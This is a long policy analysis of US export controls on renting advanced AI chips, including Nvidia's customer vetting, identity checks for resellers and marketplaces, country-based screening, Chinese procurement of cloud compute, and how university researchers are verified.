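The US rule that blacklisted Megaspeed cites a "significant risk" that the companies it lists are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). That risk is enough for a blacklisting but would not support a conviction. News reports have nonetheless described US authorities as alleging that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Singapore is still investigating, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters the day after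 the listing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Megaspeed was blacklisted seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Until then it was not on the Entity List, so a distributor or landlord that checked the list would have found nothing. Other companies in the chain do not learn of one seller's suspicion unless someone has a duty to tell them.

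"Diversion" can mean that a Chinese company uses chips that stay in Malaysia, or that somebody ships the chips to China. Customer verification helps with remote use, but a census of the machines would reveal a shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, that would be more than 7,300 chips. No check on renters would have found them, because a smuggled server has no renter.

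### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia can see further down the resale chain than most sellers because its chips are in high demand, and it has begun to use this advantage. In July 2026, it more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and began vetting buyers more strictly in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia builds a white list*.

Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026) summarises an early November Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to the Russian-language ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), Nvidia issued no document, its sales teams and regional offices passed the requirement on orally, and it applied to customers everywhere.

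Nvidia's cap was much looser than the rule the US government announced two weeks later. A cloud company with 10,000 H100 chips could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the government's limit. The cap would have kept a company under that limit only if the company had fewer than about 1,550 chips. Because the cap was a percentage, a company could also take on more Chinese customers as it grew.

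After the rule came out, distributors went much further. CNBC reported on 26 November that chip sellers had told neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows such rentals without this licence up to 12,000,000 TPP, and exempts commercial recommender systems. A distributor cannot easily check either condition, so the safe choice is to refuse any neocloud that rents to Chinese firms. A seller can be expected to do this when it is held responsible for customers it cannot see, and a Chinese online shop that wants ten chips for its product recommendations loses out.

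At the end of November, The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to give it a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026).

Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds name their customers has the same weakness. The list contains only direct customers, so if one of them is a reseller, Nvidia gets the reseller's name, not those of the reseller's customers. It also covers the customers a neocloud has or expects when it orders the chips, and those may change within months.

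Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists. Faisal reports that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late, which has nothing to do with China, and that a list of real customers helps it judge which neoclouds will succeed. Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds. A neocloud that Nvidia turns down has no published standard to cite and no right of appeal, whereas a company can appeal if the Commerce Department refuses it a licence.

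### Marketplaces and small hosts

The 2024 proposal defined a provider as any US person who offered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including free trials and parts of a single machine. It set no minimum size, so an American hobbyist who lists one graphics card on a marketplace seems to qualify. The definition leaves open whether the marketplace is also a provider. A broker who only introduces buyers to sellers probably isn't one, because the broker offers no computing.

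The hobbyist could not afford to check every renter. Suppose the card earns 40 cents an hour, is rented half the time, and each renter stays for ten hours. In a year the hobbyist has 438 renters and takes in $1,752. Checking them all at $39 each would cost about $17,000. Even automated checks at $1.50 each would use up more than a third of the income.

The marketplace can check identities far more cheaply than hosts can because it needs to check each renter only once. A renter who uses 20 hosts in a year would spend $80 and need only one $1.50 check. A marketplace can also detect when the same person rents from many hosts at once, which no single host can do. It therefore makes sense to treat the marketplace as the provider whenever it takes the payment, and to require only that hosts use it honestly. If a marketplace runs on a blockchain and has no company in charge, the law would have to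 make the owners of the machines responsible instead.

Marketplaces that rent out machines in strangers' homes and offices usually pose less risk than large resellers, because those machines lack the fast links needed to train a large model. They can still crack passwords or run a small model, so the case for identity checks is the same as for small accounts generally, with the same doubts about how much crime the checks prevent.

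Small resellers have a stronger case for relief than small marketplaces, because a reseller may have no platform to share the work with. About 99% of the telecommunications resellers in the bureau's high estimate of affected companies had 500 employees or fewer. The bureau let US resellers use a larger provider's customer identification program (CIP), so they don't have to write their own procedure, though they still have to follow the provider's.

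### Trade secrets, privacy law and customers who leave

A reseller's customer list may be the most valuable thing it owns. If it gives the names to its cloud provider, the provider's sales team could offer those customers a lower price and cut the reseller out. A contract could forbid this, but the reseller would struggle to prove a breach. An independent auditor who checks the reseller's files and reports only problems would protect the list better, unless the provider needs the names to add up orders that a customer has split up. The reseller could check its customers against the blacklist itself and report only matches, but the provider would have to trust it to run the checks.

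Privacy law is harder to overcome. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it restricts what a reseller can pass on about a company's owners more than about the company itself. A European reseller needs a legal ground for sending the owners' details to an American provider, and a duty under American law does not count, because the regulation recognises only duties under EU or member-state law. The reseller would have to rely on its own "legitimate interests", which its customers' interests can outweigh. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought its proposal was consistent with international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because exemptions applied, but resellers would have had to defend that position before European regulators.

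China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A Shanghai reseller that sells American cloud services to the university in example (d) might have to break either that law or its contract. The provider could drop a reseller that refused to follow the contract, but that would also cut off honest Chinese customers.

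In the 2021 consultation, some commenters warned that the threat of account bans would push foreign customers to providers headquartered abroad. This is plausible for ordinary servers, since a customer can move a website to a French or German host in an afternoon, and an attacker can move even faster. It is less plausible for advanced AI chips, because the November rule applies to the chips regardless of which company rents them out. The rule still covers a Chinese customer who leaves an American cloud for a Malaysian one.

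The rule's early effects fall mostly on sellers. Faisal reports that since the announcement, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips bought for data centres with Chinese customers have been put up for resale, and that the price of renting one has fallen about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Unless the resold chips' new owners and their customers face the same questions, Nvidia's checks on the first buyer won't show who ends up using the chips.

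## Customers from high-risk countries and customers tied to governments

A provider that cannot trace every customer through a chain of resellers has to choose which ones to examine closely, and governments often want it to choose by country. Under country-based scaling, the provider fully checks the identity, owners, payments and purpose of customers linked to listed countries. Everyone else gets a lighter check, such as a small card charge and a code sent to a phone.

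### What a country list saves

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 20,000 are linked to listed countries. At the earlier prices of $39 for a manual check and $1.50 for an automated one, scaling by country costs $2.25 million, against $39 million for checking everyone by hand:

20,000 × $39 + 980,000 × $1.50 = $2.25 million

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how the risk is spread among customers. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to customers the government wants to stop, and half of those are linked to listed countries. The provider would then find one such account for every 40 full checks on customers linked to listed countries, but would need 1,960 full checks to find one among the other customers.

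However, listed customers have a reason to hide the link. If half of the 500 do so, the provider finds only 250 of the 1,000 dangerous customers, or one for every 80 full checks. That is still far better than checking at random, but the other 750 get only the light check.

A country list is also easier to evade than a foreign-only rule, because a customer can claim to be from any unlisted country, such as Canada or Kenya, instead of having to pass as American. The light check therefore has to include some evidence of where the customer is based, which brings back much of the work of sorting every customer.

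### How banks use country lists

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for banks, keeps two lists of countries and revises them three times a year. The "black list" names countries whose controls on money laundering have such serious gaps that the task force asks its members to apply stricter checks to customers from them. North Korea and Iran have been on it for years, and Myanmar was added in 2022. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to a plan to fix their weaknesses. Banks should take a grey listing into account, but the task force does not ask for stricter checks on every customer from those countries and warns against cutting off whole groups of customers.

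Banks also consider a customer's country alongside other facts. A nurse from a grey-listed country who opens an account for her salary may get an ordinary check, while a Luxembourg shell company that wants to move millions gets a full one.

Country Group D:5, the list behind the chip rules, consists of countries under US arms embargo. It includes Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic as well as China, Russia and Iran. Haiti is on it for reasons unrelated to how Haitian companies use rented servers, and there is no agreed plan for a country to get itself removed. China belongs to the Financial Action Task Force and is on neither of its lists, so a cloud company that copied its bank's list would miss the country that the chip rules mostly concern.

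### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule applies the headquarters test to the D:5 countries and Macau. A Shanghai company's Irish subsidiary is covered, but an Irish company is not covered merely because it employs a Chinese engineer. The test applies regardless of a customer's ties to a government, so a private toy maker in Guangdong falls into the same group as a weapons institute in Beijing.

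The duty to get a licence depends on "knowledge", which an exporter can have without being certain. If a buyer's sales brochure advertises Chinese AI laboratories as clients, the exporter plainly knows. A new company in Johor with no website and a Hong Kong investor is harder to judge, but an exporter that ships it 2,000 chips without asking who will rent them risks being found to have avoided the facts. If the buyer truthfully names only European clients and signs a large Chinese one a year later, the exporter did not know. That duty then falls on the owner or operator of the data centre, or on whoever else makes the transfer.

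Buying foreign-made servers does not get around this. US export rules normally ignore a foreign product when American parts make up only a small share of its value, but Morrison Foerster says that sellers who know of a prohibited use can't rely on that allowance here. The rules treat a server assembled in Taiwan with American chips the same way as the chips alone.

The rule also covers "indirect" access, so it applies to a Chinese state university whether it rents through a reseller, as in example (d), or signs with the data centre. The rule would also cover a Hong Kong reseller itself. The bureau reviews applications case by case even above the 12,000,000 TPP limit, so the rule is not a ban.

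The exception for commercial recommender systems makes the customer's purpose matter as well as its country. The bureau exempts these systems because, in its view, they don't pose the same threat to national security. But purpose can be hard to check. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. Telling training from everyday use would do little to help a provider, because recommender systems need training too. A data centre would mostly have to rely on what ByteDance told it.

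### "Overseas" or "wherever located"

The bureau refers to "overseas data centers" in the summary of its November rule, but to data centres "wherever located" when it describes the binding section. The second wording also covers data centres in the United States, so the difference matters to customers who rent from one in Virginia.

Morrison Foerster describes the control as worldwide, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering any data centre, anywhere. Both are right about foreign countries. The control covers a data centre in Frankfurt or Tokyo on the same terms as one in Johor, and it is not limited to the five countries with a special licence requirement.

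Data centres in the United States still seem to fall outside the rule, because it requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. US export law defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A California distributor's sale of chips to a Virginia data centre is none of these, and chips that arrive in Virginia from a factory in Taiwan are imports. So "wherever located" means anywhere abroad. That also fits the aim BIS announced, which was to stop companies from getting around the rules through data centres "in third countries".

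Oddly, a Beijing company may be able to rent 1,000 H100 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule, while the same rental in Malaysia needs one. One possible defence is that American police can subpoena the Virginia provider, but the provider has no duty to verify the Beijing company's identity because the 2024 proposal never took effect.

### The five countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a broader country test, because it covers a Brazilian hospital as well as a company that rents to a Chinese laboratory. The bureau cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The exemption for companies with US headquarters comes with monthly reports, according to Stan.

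The Commerce Secretary can quickly add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Banks' country lists put similar pressure on governments. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

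### Chips sold to China itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some chips to China ten months before it restricted rentals abroad. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

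Among other conditions, the exporter must describe to the bureau how the Chinese buyer will verify its own customers to keep military users and blacklisted companies from getting remote access. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not give undisclosed users the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on those chips, unless the bureau agrees.

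This list of remote users has no compute threshold. A cloud company in Shanghai, where nearly every customer is Chinese, would have to list practically every customer, including someone who plans to rent one chip for an afternoon. The bureau expected the rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes an application, which might be enough time to fill in the form but not to compile the list.

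The list also covers only "intended" users, so it starts to go out of date as soon as the chips are running. A Chinese cloud provider has to keep out the Chinese military, but it has little freedom to check its users properly because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation in the country to support state intelligence work. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it has no obvious way to check most remote users inside China.

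### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau regulated remote access indirectly, by attaching conditions to chips. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the bureau regulate it directly by adding remote access to the main US export control law, alongside exports and reexports. The bill defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, when the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

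The bill does not list countries or set a compute threshold. The Secretary would decide by regulation whom to control, so a Canadian could be covered as easily as a Chinese laboratory. The bill would also close the Virginia gap, because it would apply whether or not a chip had ever left the United States. But it would leave another gap, because export law treats a company incorporated in the United States as American. The Delaware subsidiary of a Shanghai company would therefore not be a foreign person unless the bureau wrote a rule that took its parent company into account.

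The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed it before the Senate Banking Committee in August, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar followed with a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill is meant to protect companies legally when they report customers they already suspect, but it would not require them to look for suspicious customers.

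### What Chinese procurement documents showed

The best public evidence on how state-linked customers rent American compute is an August 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents in open Chinese databases. At least 11 Chinese bodies had sought restricted US technology or cloud services over the previous year, according to the report, which VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Four of them named Amazon Web Services and went through Chinese intermediaries. Renting restricted chips through the cloud did not violate US rules at the time.

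In the clearest case, Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan ($27,996) for an Amazon account with access to servers running Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, both of which US rules barred from export to China. The company Yunda Technology supplied the account. The March 2024 tender didn't include the purpose. At $2 a chip-hour, the money would rent about 19 chips for a month.

Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* names the others. Zhejiang Lab, a state-run institute, wanted to use Amazon's servers for its language model because it couldn't get enough computing power from Alibaba. It told Reuters it had dropped the purchase. A state-backed centre for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas Amazon account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. A vocational college in Fujian bought an account advertised as giving access to clusters of over 4,000 A100 chips. Amazon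 said the college's tender was nearly all for skills training and that the cloud part used no restricted chips.

Two of the 11, Sichuan University and the state-owned car maker Changan, wanted OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, the units of text by which such services charge. The other five, including Tsinghua University, wanted Nvidia chips from clouds that Reuters did not name.

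The sums are small. Together the four tenders that named Amazon came to about 1.07 million yuan, or $150,000. Only one of the 11 clearly asked for compute on the scale that the November rule addresses. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, and an A100 has a TPP of about 5,000:

500 × 8 × 5,000 = 20,000,000 TPP

That is well over the limit. But a computing centre in Hefei won the contract, and the centre's chips may have been inside China, where a rule about foreign data centres would not apply.

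Tender databases also give a skewed sample. Public bodies publish tenders, but private companies don't have to and military institutes have reasons not to. The count of 11 is therefore a minimum, and it is weak evidence about the most worrying buyers. Some of the 11 may never have received what they asked for.

The documents do support one argument for sorting customers by country. Checking names against a blacklist would have missed nearly all of these customers. The Commerce Department added USTC to the Entity List in May 2024, a month after the contract. The intermediaries Reuters named were also Chinese companies, so a provider that fully checked all Chinese customers would have checked Yunda Technology even if it had never heard of the university behind it.

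Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, and the company's own posts in Chinese promoted its access to leading AI models. Amazon changed dozens of the posts after Reuters contacted the company. Better identity checks would not have stopped legal sales that the company wanted to make.

### Degrees of government ownership

Reuters called all 11 bodies "state-linked", including a car maker, a vocational college and a chip-design centre. A rule that singles out government customers needs narrower terms. A customer is state-owned if it is part of a government or a government owns most of it. It is state-controlled if a government can appoint its leaders or direct its main decisions without owning most of it. It is state-affiliated if it depends on government money, contracts or staff but makes its own decisions.

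Ownership checks designed for shell companies work badly for customers tied to governments. The 2024 proposal defined beneficial owners as individuals, and a ministry has no individual owner. A wholly state-owned company could truthfully have named only its chief executive, as the person with substantial control, and left out the government. A provider that wants to know about government ties has to ask about them separately.

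| Customer | What ownership records show | Who directs its work | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public university, such as Shenzhen University | No shareholders; a government founded and funds it | Researchers choose projects; officials appoint the leaders | State-controlled |
| National laboratory, such as Lawrence Livermore in California | The government owns the site; a private company runs it under contract | The US Energy Department sets the programme | State-owned |
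| Telecoms company with a state shareholder | About 54% for Norway's Telenor, about 28% for Deutsche Telekom | Commercial managers | Telenor state-owned; Deutsche Telekom less clear |
| Private drone maker with army contracts | Founders and investors | Its own managers, except on army work | State-affiliated |
| Allied defence ministry | None, because it is the state | The ministry | State-owned |

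A national laboratory run by a contractor can look private because its cloud account may be in the contractor's name. Checking whether a government owns most of a telecoms company gives a clear answer, but it may not be a useful one, because majority state-owned Telenor sells phone contracts like its rivals. A provider could instead borrow a test from American anti-bribery law. In *United States v. Esquenazi* (2014), a case about payments to Haiti's telephone company, a federal appeals court asked whether the government controlled the company and whether the company performed a function that the government treated as its own. Under that test, Telenor's mobile business would matter less than a network it ran for the Norwegian army.

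"Affiliated" is too wide a term to trigger a full check, because it covers private companies with military contracts. Microsoft and Amazon both work for the Pentagon, so on that definition they are affiliated with the American state. The January rule has a better test for this case, since it bars remote access for "military end users". In export law these include armed forces, national police, intelligence services and anyone whose activities are intended to support military uses. The drone maker would probably be covered while it designs army drones, but it is less clear whether it would be covered when it trains software for crop-spraying drones that the army could also buy.

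For customers in China, the US government has mostly stopped drawing these distinctions, and the headquarters test ignores them. The usual justification is that China's 2017 intelligence law lets the government compel private companies to help it, so it has less need to own them. That is a fair reason to be wary of private Chinese companies, but it applies more widely than its supporters tend to admit. European officials make a similar complaint about American cloud companies, because US law can compel them to hand over data they hold abroad.

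### Whether to exempt allied governments

Exempting friendly governments seems like an easy way to avoid unnecessary identity checks. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, is unlikely to attack American infrastructure from rented servers, has no hidden owner, and won't want to explain its work to a cloud provider's sales staff. Under the 2024 definition, it would still have counted as a foreign customer.

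But someone would still have to verify that a customer claiming the exemption really is the ministry. Criminals already exploit companies' trust in officials. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests, some from hacked police email accounts. If ministries could skip verification, criminals would find a stolen government email address more useful than a stolen passport for opening an account.

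It would be safer to keep the identity check for ministries and drop the questions about owners and purpose. A provider can confirm a ministry's identity in a few minutes through its country's embassy or a published switchboard number. Only the ministry itself should get this treatment. A state-owned company or investment fund in an allied country may have foreign partners, as the Singapore joint venture in an earlier example did, so it needs the same checks as any other company.

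Deciding which countries count as allies is difficult. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and the United States designated Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019, yet both are among the five countries that now need a licence for advanced chips. The exemption for American companies does not cover a Thai ministry.

### Nationality, displacement and diplomacy

The bureau has a good case for calling its November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already apply the headquarters test to companies that buy chips, so they have the definitions, databases and staff to apply it to companies that rent them. A test based on behaviour might be fairer, but exporters would have to learn it from scratch.

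Fairness is the most common objection. The headquarters test applies to companies, which makes it much less objectionable than a test of individuals' nationality, but the people who apply it may end up judging individuals too. A sales clerk who has to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China can easily start with customers who have Chinese names. US civil rights law forbids refusing someone a contract because of their ancestry, and export controls do not change that. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against immigrants with the right to work in the United States. The remedy is to tell providers exactly which facts count, such as a registered head office or a parent company's address, and that birthplace and surname do not.

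Displacement is a more serious problem, and the bureau's own list is evidence of it. Chinese demand reached data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia partly because the chips could not go to China. The remote-access control applies in every foreign country, so moving the rental from Jakarta to Manila no longer avoids it, but moving the customer's headquarters might. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A move like that may be a real departure, with new staff and new investors, or it may involve only a registered address and a bank account. The headquarters test does not distinguish between the two unless somebody checks where the managers work.

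Finally, the governments that draw up these lists have other interests in the countries concerned. In 2019 EU governments unanimously rejected a European Commission list of money-laundering risks that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. American chip policy has also changed repeatedly. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule during a trade truce with China, opened sales of the H200 in January and restricted rentals in November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as one that "sends a message to the CCP", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

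None of that makes China a low-risk country for chip exports. It does mean that a provider can't treat a country's absence from the list as evidence of safety, or expect the list to stay the same throughout a three-year contract. A provider that records the headquarters and ultimate parent of every large customer, including those from countries not on the list, can apply a new list the day it appears, without first having to collect that information from customers it hadn't asked.

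## University, academic and public research users

A provider can learn almost nothing about who is using a university's account from where the university is headquartered. Ohio State University is a state institution in Columbus regardless of who logs in. One institution signs the contract, but tens of thousands of people may use the account, and thousands of them leave every summer. Many users are foreign nationals who live in the country lawfully. American universities had about 1.1 million international students in 2023–24.

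Ownership checks are also hard to apply to universities. Under the 2024 proposal, the University of Toronto would have been a foreign customer. Nobody owns 25% of it, so its American provider would have had to identify and verify the people with "substantial control", probably starting with the president. The university would also have had to list every location where the service was used, including students' homes.

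Universities also rent out compute. *Comments of the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation* (2026), a response to a proposed rule on federal grants, describes 110 institutions that run their own research computing. Indiana University's Jetstream2, which gives researchers elsewhere virtual machines, seems to fit the broad definition of a provider in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal. If so, the university would have needed a customer identification program (CIP), with its foreign users as the customers. The bureau evidently left such universities out of its low estimate of 25 affected providers.

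### How a research user gets an account

A university first checks a student's identity through enrolment. An American university usually asks a foreign student for a copy of her passport, because it issues the form she needs for her visa. It then confirms her enrolment to the government every term. The doctoral student in example (e) is therefore better documented than almost any ordinary cloud customer, but the university holds the documents. Enrolment is a weaker check at colleges that admit nearly everyone online. In 2024, California's community colleges estimated that about a quarter of their applicants were fake, mostly created to collect financial aid.

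The student then uses federated login, in which her home university vouches for her to other organisations:

1. She opens the website of, say, a supercomputing centre and picks her university from a list.
2. The site sends her browser to the university's own login page, where she enters her password and confirms the login on her phone.
3. The university returns a signed message with an identifier for her and often her name, email address and role, such as "student".
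4. The centre checks the signature against a key that the university has published through a federation, a group of institutions that accept one another's logins.

The centre never sees the user's password or passport. In the United States the main identity federation is InCommon, and a service called eduGAIN links it to national federations in about 80 countries.

A valid signature shows which university vouched for a user, but not how carefully it checked. Under a standard written by REFEDS, an international group of federations, a university can label a login with a low, medium or high level of identity checking, and can state that its information about the person's role is at most a month or a day old. These labels matter because the university population changes every term, but they are voluntary and many universities don't send them.

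Finally, the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, has to describe the work and ask for computing time. Once the programme approves the project, the investigator adds the people who will use that time. The centre therefore learns what the computing time is for, which a commercial provider rarely does. But the investigator has to remember to remove people who leave.

### The rules of four public programmes

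The US National Science Foundation funds ACCESS, a network of research computers at American universities, and launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. EuroHPC is the European Union's supercomputing programme, and Britain has its own AI Research Resource.

| Programme | Who may lead a project | How team members get in |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Researchers and teachers at US universities and non-profits; graduate students, with an adviser's support, for the smallest projects | The leader adds them, and each registers an account |
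| NAIRR pilot | US-based researchers and teachers, including some at public agencies and small firms with federal grants | The organisation supplying the compute sets up accounts for the approved team |
| EuroHPC | Researchers and companies in the EU or in countries that take part in its research programmes | The centre that hosts the supercomputer opens the accounts |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK-based researchers, with some routes open to companies | The leader invites them, and they log in through their home institution |

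All four programmes decide eligibility mainly by where the project leader works, and none reserves leadership for the country's own citizens. For example, an Indian professor in Ohio can lead an ACCESS project and could add an American professor in Delhi to the team, but the American could not lead one.

Public supercomputing centres differ in how they identify team members. Cineca, the Italian centre that runs EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer, has each user upload an identity document. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, relies on the login of the user's home institution and issues access certificates that expire within a day, so someone who steals one has little time to use it.

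Most of these projects are small. The British programme's entry route offers up to 10,000 chip-hours, worth $20,000 at the earlier price of $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10²² operations, or 1/7,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold.

The programmes also serve people outside universities, so a rule written for universities would not fit every user. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised on planning the NAIRR, it described four typical users: an undergraduate, a doctoral-level researcher, a professor with exceptional computing needs and an entrepreneur.

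### Credits and classes that leave no payment trail

Free and trial accounts, which the 2024 proposal also covered, may have no payment for a provider to record. A researcher with cloud credits from the NAIRR pilot has an award number instead of a payment card. The number is better evidence of identity because it can be traced to an approved project and its named leader rather than to a bank.

Teaching accounts provide less evidence of who the user is. Microsoft gives eligible students $100 of Azure credit without asking for a payment card, and checks their status mainly through a university email address. Someone who enrolled at a college under a false name may have a genuine address and so pass the check. In other schemes, the teacher receives a batch of codes and hands them out. Only the class list then connects a code to a person, and that connection is lost if a student posts the code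 on a forum.

Checking every student's documents by hand would cost more than the compute for many courses. If 300 students each use one chip for ten hours, the compute costs $6,000, while manual checks at $39 each would cost $11,700. Automated checks at $1.50 each would cost $450, but students might have to repeat them for every provider the course uses. Tying each code to a university login costs almost nothing and stops strangers from redeeming it, but a student could still lend out the login.

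### Checking the university, each user, or the university's own checks

The lightest rule requires the provider to verify only the university. This loses little information about doctoral students, as long as the university can match a login to a person when investigators ask. A visiting researcher from Brazil who spends six months on campus is usually almost as well documented, because the university has often sponsored the visa. A collaborator in Warsaw who never visits may be much harder to identify, because many universities create guest accounts at a professor's request and may record little more than a name and an email address. A university that charges an outside laboratory for time on its account might also be reselling compute, and under the 2024 proposal an American university would have lost its exemption if the laboratory was foreign.

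A provider that verifies every user closes that gap, because the collaborator has to show a passport, but it repeats work for everyone else. For a university with 40,000 members, automated checks would cost $60,000 and manual ones $1.56 million. The student in (e) would show a second organisation the passport that her university already has on file, and the provider would learn her nationality, which it doesn't need in order to trace an attack. The university could not simply send the information instead, because the federal student privacy law lets universities release names and enrolment dates quite freely, but generally not citizenship.

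The third possibility is for the university to vouch for its users under audited standards. The provider would accept only logins that carry a label for the strength of the identity check and a recent confirmation that the person still belongs to the university. The university would keep the documents, identify a user in response to a subpoena, and let an auditor sample its files, as a cloud company might sample a reseller's. The student in (e) would notice no change. The Brazilian visitor could use either university's login if both met the standard. The Warsaw collaborator would log in through a Polish university. If that university did not meet the standard, the American host would have to check his documents or refuse the account. Manual checks for 200 such guests a year would cost the host $7,800.

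Institutions vary too much for vouching to work everywhere at once. About 5,500 US institutions take part in federal student aid programmes, from community colleges and small religious schools to large research universities (American Council on Education, 2024). InCommon has just over 1,000 members, some of which are not colleges. A small college could rely on a shared service run by a state network or a larger university. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) studied a similar "consortium" approach for cloud companies that wanted exemption from the 2024 identification duty.

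Vouching also means that a login stolen from one institution can be used to break into computers at others. In May 2020, attackers used stolen university logins to mine cryptocurrency on supercomputers across Europe. Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, had to be shut down and its users' passwords and keys replaced. The stolen logins reportedly came from universities in Poland, Canada and China. Short-lived certificates like Isambard-AI's would have limited the damage, but checking the real users' passports would not have helped.

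A home university can confirm who a researcher is, but the provider or the project's leader still has to judge whether to accept them. China's academic federation belongs to eduGAIN, so a Chinese state university can accurately confirm the identity of a researcher whom US rules would bar from the system.

### Laws that already sort researchers

When a university releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, even in a laboratory conversation, US export law treats this as an export to that person's country. The commercial export rules go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a student who was born in Iran and became Canadian usually counts as Canadian.

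These laws define "foreign" differently from the 2024 proposal. *Foreign Person*, a page from UW Research at the University of Washington, reproduces the definition in the arms export rules, which includes people on study and work visas but not green-card holders or people with protected status, such as refugees. The student in (e) is therefore foreign when her supervisor shows her a controlled drone design. Under the 2024 proposal, she would have counted as a US person if she had opened a cloud account that evening, because she was in the United States.

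The main relief universities have from export controls is the exclusion for fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 set out the policy in 1985, and the export rules now exempt technology that arises from such research and that researchers intend to publish. The exclusion does not apply when researchers accept restrictions on publishing for proprietary or national security reasons. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

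An identity check does not restrict publication, so it seems compatible with the exclusion. But if a provider's contract barred certain nationalities from the account, university lawyers would have to ask whether the researchers had accepted a national security restriction, and the university might be discriminating against its own students.

The exclusion covers only technology, so a university can't use it to ship AI chips abroad. But running a program on a chip does not teach a foreign student how to make one, and merely using the university's machines is generally not an export to her.

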